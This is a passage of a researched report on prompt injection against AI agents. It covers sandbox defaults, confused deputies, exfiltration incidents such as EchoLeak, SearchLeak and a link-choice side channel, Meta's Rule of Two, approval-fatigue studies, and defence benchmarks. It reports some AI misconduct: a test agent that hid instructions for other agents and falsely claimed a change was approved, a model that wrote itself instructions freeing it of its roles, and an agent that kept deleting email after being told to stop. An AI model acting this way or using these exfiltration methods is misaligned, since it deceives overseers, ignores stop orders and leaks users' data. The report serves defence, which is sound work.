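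Hiding the token doesn't stop an agent from misusing it. Suppose the token allows both reading bug reports and deleting projects. If planted text leads the agent to request a deletion, the proxy adds the token and the service deletes the project. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol warns of confused deputy attacks on proxy servers that connect agents to other services.

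To prevent this, the proxy has to check what each request does as well as where it goes. It could allow requests that read bug reports and refuse those that delete projects. This is per-call authorization applied to network traffic. A token that can't delete projects is safer still, because it prevents deletions even if the proxy's rules contain a mistake. If several agents share a proxy, the proxy must identify which agent sent each request, or one agent could use another's token.

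### What coding agents enforce by default

Claude Code and Codex both offer most of these protections, but their defaults differ. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Until then, Claude Code relies on permission rules and approval requests. Codex restricts commands by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026.

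| Control | Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex on a user's computer (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections by commands | Permission rules | No sites allowed until someone approves them or adds them to the settings | Off unless the user approves or enables them |
| Writes outside the project | Permission rules | Blocked, apart from temporary files and folders the user adds | Blocked, apart from temporary files, unless the user approves |
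| Writes to configuration files | Permission rules | Blocked for a long list of files | Blocked for the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, the user can run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

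Even with the sandbox on, commands can read most files on the computer, including those that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them. Approving a site normally allows it for the rest of the session, whereas NVIDIA wants a new approval for every exception.

An exception can also let a command run outside the sandbox without the user noticing. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, usually after asking the user or a second model. If the user has already allowed that command with a permission rule, the retry runs without a prompt, so a rule written to avoid interruptions can also remove the file and network limits. Administrators can turn these retries off.

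If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Even an AI developer can get isolation wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached external organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Protection of configuration files also has gaps. OpenAI describes `.codex` and `.agents` as protected when those folders already exist. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from creating protected files that don't exist yet, by temporarily putting empty, read-only files in their place. But neither company's list of protected project files includes CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold instructions that the agents load automatically. Developers often want an agent to update these files. If planted text leads the agent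 to add a harmful instruction, later sessions may follow it as though the developer had written it.

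## How does manipulated content get past permissions?

A harmful instruction in AGENTS.md gets past a sandbox because the sandbox lets the agent write to that file. Planted text can do harm this way without breaking any permission, by using whatever the permissions leave open. The remedy depends on which safeguard was missing:

| What happens | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|
| The attacker fills in part of a permitted call | A limit on what each argument may contain |
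| Several permitted tools together leak private data | A rule about where data may go |
| Planted text survives in a file or memory that later sessions trust | Labels that stay with stored data |
| Software treats a stranger's text as the user's | A correct label when the text enters |
| The agent's choice among permitted actions reveals a secret | A limit on what an observer can learn from those choices |
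| False text misleads the user without a forbidden call | A visible boundary between the assistant's words and a stranger's |

### A permitted message to Alice

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the week's project emails and send Alice a progress report on Slack. A rule allows messages to Alice with any text and refuses messages to anyone else. If *m* is the text of a message, the permitted set is

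*A* = {(Alice, *m*) : *m* is any text}.

One of the emails comes from an attacker. The rule stops the agent from writing to the attacker, but the attacker can still influence *m*:

- The message may give Alice a false deadline or a link to a fake login page. She is likely to trust it because it comes from a colleague's account.
- It may include private details from other emails that Alice shouldn't see.
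- If Alice has an agent that reads her messages, the planted instructions may reach that agent, which has permissions of its own.

The attacker had no authority to message Alice in the user's name, so the agent is a confused deputy even though it messaged the right person.

A stricter rule could limit the message to "on track", "delayed" or "finished". The attacker could then choose among three reports at most, which is about 1.6 bits of influence, but Alice would learn very little about the project. A compromise is to send one of these statuses with a marked quotation from the emails, so Alice can tell which words came from someone else, though she might still believe a false claim in the quotation.

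Attacks seem to work better when the user has asked the agent to take an action. Narisetty and colleagues attacked a small open model with no defence, using eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. The attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time in Slack, 19.0% in banking and never in the office workspace. They attribute the difference to the tasks. Slack and banking users had asked the agent to post a message or pay someone, and the agent could carry out the attacker's action along with the user's. Workspace users had mostly asked for information, and the agent answered them and ignored the planted text.

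A check on the recipient or account would stop many of these attacks. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only calls the policy permits, so nobody knows how much an attacker could achieve that way. They propose testing this next.

### The lethal trifecta

Stealing data usually takes more than one tool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker do it:

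- The agent can access private data.
- It reads content that an attacker may have written.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

One of his examples, GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, had all three. It let an agent read issues that anyone can file in public projects, read the user's private projects, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. An attacker could file an issue that led the agent to put private information into a pull request the attacker could read.

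A rule that checks each call separately would probably allow all of this, because developers read issues, read private code and open pull requests every day. The permitted flow rule in FIDES would block the pull request because the public isn't allowed to read the private project. A simpler control is to limit each session to one project, so that an agent reading a public issue has no private code to leak.

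Willison warns that the third property is easy to overlook. A tool that loads an image, contacts a web service or shows the user a link can carry data out. His posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” describe a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a web page disguised as an integration guide led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code. Antigravity then sent them out by having a sub-agent visit a malicious site in a browser.

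Companies usually fix these flaws in their own products by closing the route the data took, but nobody does this for users who connect tools from several makers. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination. He doesn't accept detectors as a substitute because, he writes, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and work files. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June.

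*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how one email to an employee could leak company data. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. Text planted in the email led Copilot to put private details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

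Three safeguards failed:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A detector for planted instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It recognised only some ways of writing a link |
| A list of sites from which the app could load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

The Microsoft service was another confused deputy. The app trusted it, and it used its own network access for whoever supplied the address.

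Copilot had no tool for sending email. The data leaked when the employee's app displayed the answer, which required no tool call. A reference monitor that covers only tool calls would have missed the leak, so it would not have met Anderson's requirement to check every access.

Reddy and Gujral propose, among other remedies, putting tags around outside text and instructing the model never to obey it, but this still relies on the model to follow the instruction. An app that never loads outside content automatically would have blocked this route whatever the model wrote, although the attacker could still have hoped that a user would click a link. Keeping outside email away from internal files would also have worked. Microsoft reportedly added options for this, but Copilot may miss relevant messages when they are used.

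Nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak, and Willison lists 14 earlier prompt injection attacks designed to steal data from commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection causing data theft in a production system is therefore too strong. EchoLeak stands out because the victim didn't have to click anything.

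### Planted text that outlasts the task

Planted text can also stay in a file after the agent has finished. According to Willison's posts tagged “prompt-injection”, Håkon Måløy described an attack on Copilot for Word in July 2026 that spreads from document to document. When someone uses a document with hidden instructions as a source for a new one, Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request, change the draft accordingly and copy the instructions into it. The new document can then affect the next person who uses it, even if they never open the original. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but no fix so far covers the whole class of attack.

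Every step of the attack uses a normal permission, since Copilot's job is to read and write documents. The danger grows if a company trusts any document that an employee saved, because the attacker's text becomes trusted as soon as Copilot copies it into an employee's file. A later agent may then take permissions from that text.

Labels can prevent this only if they stay with the file. If the software discards them when it saves a document, nothing in the next session shows that part of the text came from a stranger. For files that hold instructions or policies, it is safer to stop the agent from editing them at all, as NVIDIA recommends for configuration files.

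An attacker can also target the model that writes the policy. Narisetty and colleagues tried this against Progent with text that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step, already approved. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary attack on the same defence. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to take the action, so the low success rate may be due as much to the wording as to Progent.

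A model can also write unwanted instructions into its own memory without an attacker's involvement. Willison discusses a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a model in training summarised its work and then added instructions telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's later behaviour in that run and found such additions extremely rare. But a system that takes permissions from summaries could have treated the invented text as the user's.

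### A link that spoke for the user

Most designs trust the user's request, so text that enters as part of that request gets the most trusted label. SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, is an example. The address of a Copilot search page can contain a query, which Copilot treated as a prompt from the user even though the link's creator had written it.

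An employee who clicked the link therefore submitted the attacker's instructions without typing anything. Combined with two other weaknesses, this could expose emails, security codes and files. The Next Web notes that filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to catch the link, because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. Microsoft's June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), states that the company has fully fixed the flaw and that users don't need to act.

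Integrity labels wouldn't have helped if the software had applied them to the search box as a whole, because everything in the box would have counted as the user's own text. The software has to record who wrote the text, and a query from a link should start as untrusted. Copilot could also show the query and wait for the user to submit it. Submitting it would be an endorsement, although a hurried user might endorse something harmful.

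Narisetty and colleagues think every system they surveyed under-specifies how these first labels are assigned. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. If a developer forgets to label a field, manipulated content in that field could therefore pass as trusted. Under fail-safe defaults, unlabelled data would count as untrusted.

### What a choice of links can reveal

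Explicit secrecy in FIDES doesn't cover what an agent reveals through its choice of actions, and Anthropic's Claude chat assistant had a leak of this kind. The assistant remembers facts about its users and can open web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let it open only exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't get it to add private data to an address and open the result.

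In July 2026, Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in this rule. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A malicious site could offer a series of links and persuade Claude to choose among them based on what it knew about the user. Each address was fixed in advance and contained nothing private, but the site's owner could see which ones Claude opened. Paul used this method to recover the user's name, home city and employer.

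With 26 links on each page, each visit can reveal up to 4.7 bits, so ten visits can distinguish among about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) possibilities. Checking each address for private text would not detect this.

Anthropic closed the gap by stopping Claude from following links on the pages it fetches. Which search result Claude opens can still reveal a little to the owner of those pages, but an attacker has far less control over search results than over their own site. Browsing in a separate session without the user's memories would protect them completely, but the assistant could no longer use them to choose what to read.

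According to Narisetty and colleagues, an attacker can exploit one of CaMeL's side channels by triggering an error. If the error occurs only for certain private values, anyone who can see whether the next step happened learns something about those values.

### False alerts in a summary

Some attacks need no tool call because the user carries out the harmful action. The security firm Permiso found that text appended to an email could make Copilot include a believable security alert in its summary of the email. A user who followed the alert might give the attacker a password.

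Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, told reporters that the false alert became much more convincing once it appeared inside the assistant's interface (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). A summary doesn't look like the strange emails people have learned to distrust.

A permission check can't catch this, because the user asked for both actions, reading the email and showing a summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harm from their goals. The remaining controls concern what the user sees. The software can remove links that came from untrusted email, show the source beside each statement, and display real security alerts in a distinct style that the model can't reproduce. Limiting the summary to fixed fields, such as the sender and date, would leave less room for deception but omit most of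 what people want from a summary.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and widens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

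An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta's rule mainly adds changing state, which means altering something outside the conversation, to Willison's trifecta, which concerns theft. An agent that reads web pages and manages private files but can't send anything out lacks one part of the trifecta, yet planted text can still lead it to delete the files. Under Meta's rule, that agent has all three properties. Willison welcomes the change for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

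Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways, each meant to prevent an attacker from stealing the inbox. Other attacks remain possible in every version:

| Properties | Meta's email assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads email only from trustworthy senders | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account, or the sender forwards planted text |
| A and C | Has no access to sensitive data or systems | Planted text makes the agent send spam or publish false claims |
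| A and B | Sends new email only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | False text reaches the user or a trusted recipient |

Willison soon added an objection to the second row. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changes to state as safe, but he argues that it can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that fills in web forms could post abuse or place fake orders. He acknowledges that making an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta does describe the rule as protection against the most serious consequences of injection, and says it doesn't solve problems such as spam, misinformation and the agent's own mistakes.

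The setup in the third row is less secure than it looks, because an agent that can email trusted recipients can still communicate externally, like the agent that may send Alice any text. The restriction protects the inbox from strangers but doesn't protect the recipients.

It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. At the time of EchoLeak, Copilot's tools gave it only A and B, since it couldn't send email. In practice it also had C, because the app loaded images from its answers. SearchLeak hid A in a similar way by making a stranger's text look like the user's request. In Meta's stricter example, a travel assistant can only open web addresses that come from trusted sources, not from the agent itself. The leak in Claude shows why the sources must also be trusted, since Claude didn't construct any of the addresses it opened.

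The rule also leaves a gap because it covers only one session at a time. Suppose an agent with A and C reads a stranger's document and copies an attacker's planted text into a new file. Starting a new session clears the conversation, but the file remains. A different agent, with B and C, then reads the file because it trusts the company's own documents. Each session appears to follow the rule, but the attacker's text has reached an agent that can use private data and send it out.

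Meta allows an agent to switch properties within a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Any text an attacker planted on a web page the agent read is still in the conversation after the switch, so the software must also stop the agent from changing anything in those systems. Otherwise an attacker who can no longer steal the records might still alter them.

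The rule is most useful as a quick test of a design before anyone writes detailed policies. Following it reliably prevents theft if one property is truly absent. But an assistant that reads strangers' email, knows the user's affairs and replies on the user's behalf needs all three properties, so the rule only requires that someone supervise it.

### Are attackers using these methods?

Security researchers found all three of the Copilot flaws with official vulnerability numbers, and none has any known victims. Their severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's advisory and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026):

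| Flaw | What the user had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot as usual | 9.3 |
| False alerts in summaries | Ask for a summary and believe it | 7.1 |
| SearchLeak | Click one link | 6.5 |

Microsoft nevertheless rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. For the false alerts, a March 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found no exploitation (GCVE, 2026).

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody used these flaws. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen nothing more unusual than a broken image.

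In April 2026, Google published the results of a broader search for planted instructions. Its researchers searched for phrases common in prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers had Gemini judge whether the text looked out of place, then checked the results by hand.

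Many of the remaining injections were meant to change an assistant's tone as a prank, add context to a summary, promote a business or keep AI systems away, rather than to attack the reader. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer, but they were simple, and it considered the deletion example unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

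Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase may be only a small number of them. The search could also miss unusual wording, and the archive excludes most social media and anything behind a login. It also excludes email, which is how the attacker's text reached Copilot in EchoLeak and in the false alerts. The study therefore shows what people leave on public pages for any agent that visits, but provides little evidence about attacks on a chosen company.

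Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now worth more to attackers and can automate the attacks. Willison reports an early example from July 2026, when a test by the UK's AI Security Institute went wrong. An agent with internet access, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. It hid instructions for other coding agents in a bug report and left a message for the next agent falsely claiming that the change had been approved. The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm.

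## When should a person approve an action?

Meta's rule calls for a person's approval when an agent needs all three risky properties. Other designs do the same when their rules can't settle a case. Progent can prompt the user for approval before it expands a policy, and MiniScope does so before it adds a scope. The software can compare a call with a rule, but it often has no information about whether the user wants it. For example, if a manager's email tells an employee's agent to pay a new supplier, the employee may remember hiring that supplier last week, even though no list or label records it.

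Which actions need approval also depends on the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. The paper reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents often either ask for permission very frequently or leave the decision to a model that users cannot inspect or control much.

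Asking a person to approve an action only helps if they consider the request. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it takes time, so they may pay less attention. This is usually called approval fatigue. Researchers have measured how people answer agents' requests, though much of the data comes from one company.

### How people answer requests

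Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve requests carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Anthropic also tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

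People might do better at work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Some of the decline may also come from people who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change, having a model review commands instead of the user. But even if real developers rejected three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

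Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. In answers that could overlap, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, which suggests reserving approval requests for those actions.

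However, people don't necessarily make better decisions when they are asked to approve fewer actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a model flagged. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

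| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model decides some, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came up. It isn't clear why people who saw fewer requests approved a larger share of them. Stricter people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no requests for it, so the requests went to more lenient people. That would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

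The stakes were also imaginary, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the group that decided everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

### Ways to ask less often

NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common safeguard for coding agents, and wants it to become a rarely used fallback. Under its scheme, an administrator blocks access to the most sensitive files, and no approval can lift the block. The agent does ordinary work inside the project without asking, so a person has to consider only unforeseen cases.

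Another option is to let one approval cover similar calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which offers the user several boundaries for an approval. If an agent tries to search for prices, the user can allow searches anywhere in the sales folder. Later searches in that folder run without another request, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers one. In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary.

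In a study, 16 participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with these boundaries as with an ordinary "always allow" button. That should reduce interruptions, but a careless approval also lasts longer. NVIDIA instead demands a new approval each time an agent breaks an isolation rule, which should increase interruptions but keep a careless approval from lasting.

A model can also approve or refuse actions in the person's place, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Willison points out that the other 11% would still have got through. The testers refused only six of those, so using both would have stopped 943.

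The model did somewhat worse on real cases. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

When an agent asks for approval also matters. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), current agents typically finish a task before the user inspects the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm at points during the task. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests letting an agent act tentatively and undoing its changes if the person refuses. This would suit document edits but not emails, which can't be reliably recalled.

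### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two ways to measure how much an agent depends on people, in the February 2026 paper that introduced Prudentia. Most of the team works at Microsoft. An intervention is one occasion on which the agent needs a person's decision. Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks. Let *S* be the set of tasks it completes and *v*ᵢ the number of interventions in task *i*. Then

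human-in-the-loop load = Σ *v*ᵢ, taken over every *i* in *S*,

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks in *S* with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

The load is the total number of interventions in completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the task completion rate when each task may use at most *k* interventions.

Three invented tasks can be used to compare two versions of an agent. One version checks labels and asks a person to approve only the calls that fail the check. The other asks before every consequential call, such as a payment or an email.

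| Task | Outcome | Requests with label checks | Requests when it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the manager a report | completed | 0 | 1 |
| Pay two bills and email the receipts | completed | 2 | 3 |
| Rebook a trip | failed | 5 | 6 |

With label checks, the load is 0 + 2 = 2. TCR@0 and TCR@1 are both 1/3, and TCR@2 is 2/3. For the version that always asks, the load is 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 0, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 1/3, and TCR@3 is 2/3.

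The failed task adds nothing to either load. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failures because they expect a user to notice that the agent is making no progress and stop it. An agent can therefore have a low load merely because it fails often, so the load needs to appear beside the completion rate.

### What to compare a defence with

If the same agent ran with no checks and asked nobody, it would complete two of the three tasks, or 67%. The version with label checks completes 33% if it may not ask anyone. In a paper that compared these two figures, the defence would appear to lower the completion rate by 33 percentage points.

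Kolluri and colleagues object that this holds the two agents to different standards. The undefended agent makes every consequential call as though someone had approved it, so its score is the completion rate with unlimited interventions (TCR@∞), while the defended agent's score is the rate with none (TCR@0). The 23-point drop for FIDES with o1 comes from this kind of comparison.

If both agents may ask a person for approval, each completes 67% of the invented tasks, but the agent with label checks makes half as many requests. If neither may ask and both must refuse any consequential call they can't clear, the agent with label checks completes 33% of the tasks and the other completes none.

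The right comparison depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. A company that already requires approval for every payment gains from the defence, but someone who would have bypassed all checks, as many Claude Code users do, loses completed tasks in return for the protection.

### Approving actions or endorsing data

Prudentia adds planning to the label checks of FIDES. It gives the planning model the conversation's current trust level and the rule for each tool, so the model can look for a sequence of calls that follows those rules. Before revealing untrusted text, the model must explain why it needs it and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then read the text as untrusted or ask the user to endorse it.

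Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the choice with an email listing ten tasks that each require a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. But the agent can carry out every task after asking the user only once, if the user endorses the email.

However, the endorsement covers the whole email. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the list, that instruction now counts as trusted, and the label check will allow the resulting call. With ten separate approvals, the user would at least have seen the strange payment on its own, with its amount and account number.

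An endorsement can also weaken protection for private data. Prudentia does not let users clear private data for release in general, because whether release is appropriate depends on the situation. But it keeps the FIDES rule that data can be sent out if the context is trusted. An instruction planted in an endorsed email could therefore make the agent send private data to an outsider without another approval request.

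Approving ten actions in a row is tiring, and people may pay more attention to a single larger decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This is weak evidence that they pay more attention to plans, because they may just disagree with plans more often. Asking the user to endorse a whole text seems reasonable when the text is short and the user can confirm who wrote it. If the text is a list that includes payments, a developer could require the endorsement and still ask the user to approve each payment.

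Some tasks don't need a person's approval. In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Because no consequential call would follow, Prudentia read the untrusted text without an endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. When approval is needed, an attacker who can influence what the approval request displays may deceive the person answering it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safer displays to future work.

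### Prudentia on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with three other agents on AgentDojo's user tasks, running each test five times. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the averages were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited interventions | Completed with none | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, always asks before consequential calls | 70.1% | 32.8% | 48.6 |
| Basic with label checks | 70.1% | 42.5% | 34.6 |
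| FIDES | 75.7% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| Prudentia | 73.2% | 59.4% | 19.2 |

FIDES required 1.9 times as many approval requests as Prudentia and had a slightly higher completion rate. Over AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Prudentia required roughly one request for every four completed tasks, and FIDES one for every two.

The advantage varies a great deal between models:

| Model | Load: FIDES | Load: Prudentia | Completed with none: FIDES | Completed with none: Prudentia |
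|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, Prudentia required approval three times as often as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without it. With GPT-5, Prudentia required approval less than a fifth as often as FIDES. That is a much larger improvement than the paper's headline figure of "up to 1.9×", which comes from the two models in its main charts. With o3-mini, the difference in how often the two systems required approval is small enough to be chance.

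WASP tests agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. The user asks the agent to add a comment or upvote a post on a page where an attacker has planted instructions. Attacks hijacked the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab tests and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit tests, depending on the model. These figures include cases in which the agent abandoned the user's task but didn't achieve the attacker's goal. No attack hijacked Prudentia, which needed no interventions. The basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 interventions per task.

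That zero is less impressive than it looks, because Prudentia could keep all untrusted text hidden. An agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading any of it. FIDES did about as well, and the tests provide little evidence about endorsement.

The AgentDojo figures come from benign runs, and Kolluri and colleagues generously assumed that a person would approve the requests in every completed task and stop any consequential call caused by an attack. However, Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. A load of 19.2 therefore measures how often Prudentia would interrupt someone, not how well that person would answer.

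Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks also cannot replace approval as protection against the agent's own mistakes. For example, if the assistant tries to send a summary to a former manager with a similar name, the call can pass the trusted action check without a request for approval, provided nothing untrusted influenced the choice of recipient.

### Must a person always be involved?

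MeriTalk (2026) reports that US officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October disagreed about how closely people should be involved in agents' work. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that "[the] human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He suggested letting agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

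They may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean either approving every call or supervising the agent. MeriTalk doesn't report which Phogat meant. If he meant approving every call, the evidence is against him. An official who clicks through hundreds of requests a day gives the agency someone to hold responsible but will probably miss most of the dangerous ones.

Rojas's alternative has a different weakness. Restricted privileges prevent some harm, but monitoring often detects the rest only after it has happened. Late detection is acceptable for a badly edited document, which someone can restore, but not for a leaked law enforcement file.

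Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told the same conference that staff responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". The switch would have to work outside the model, for example by revoking the agent's credentials, because an agent may not stop when told to. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop.

On this evidence, Rojas's argument is stronger for routine steps and Phogat's for irreversible ones. An agency could let an agent read and draft freely within narrow permissions, but require a person's approval before it pays, deletes or discloses anything. This works only if approval requests are rare enough for someone to read each one.

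## How well do these designs hold up in tests, and what do they cost?

Letting an agent work alone within narrow permissions makes sense only if the permissions hold under attack and still let the agent do its job. AgentDojo is the usual benchmark for both conditions, but the attack texts planted in it are older than most of the defences.

Testing a filter on a fixed set of texts can make it look more effective than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, the filter that scores text for signs of planted instructions, against AgentDojo's standard attack, a message that claims to come from the user and orders the assistant to do something else first. The attack never succeeded with any of the five models they tried. They then used software to rewrite the planted texts. One new version was an ordinary-looking bill that named the attacker's account and contained no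 sentence that read like an order. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

A benchmark measures the average success rate of a fixed list of attack texts, but an attacker needs only one text that works, and it may not be on the list.

An attacker can't get a forbidden call past a fixed rule by rewording the attack. An attacker who knows the rule therefore has to manipulate the model that writes the rules or reach the goal through calls the rules allow.

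### A small test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to persuade the model that writes Progent's policies. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attack goal in that setting, and repeated the test three times. They left out the travel setting because the model got stuck in long loops.

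The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard one, and the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as necessary and already approved.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent, fixed attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under the fixed attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
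| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent cut the success of the fixed attack to about a sixth. The adaptive attack's low success rate may be due to its milder wording. The study didn't run the adaptive text against an undefended agent, which would have helped to settle this.

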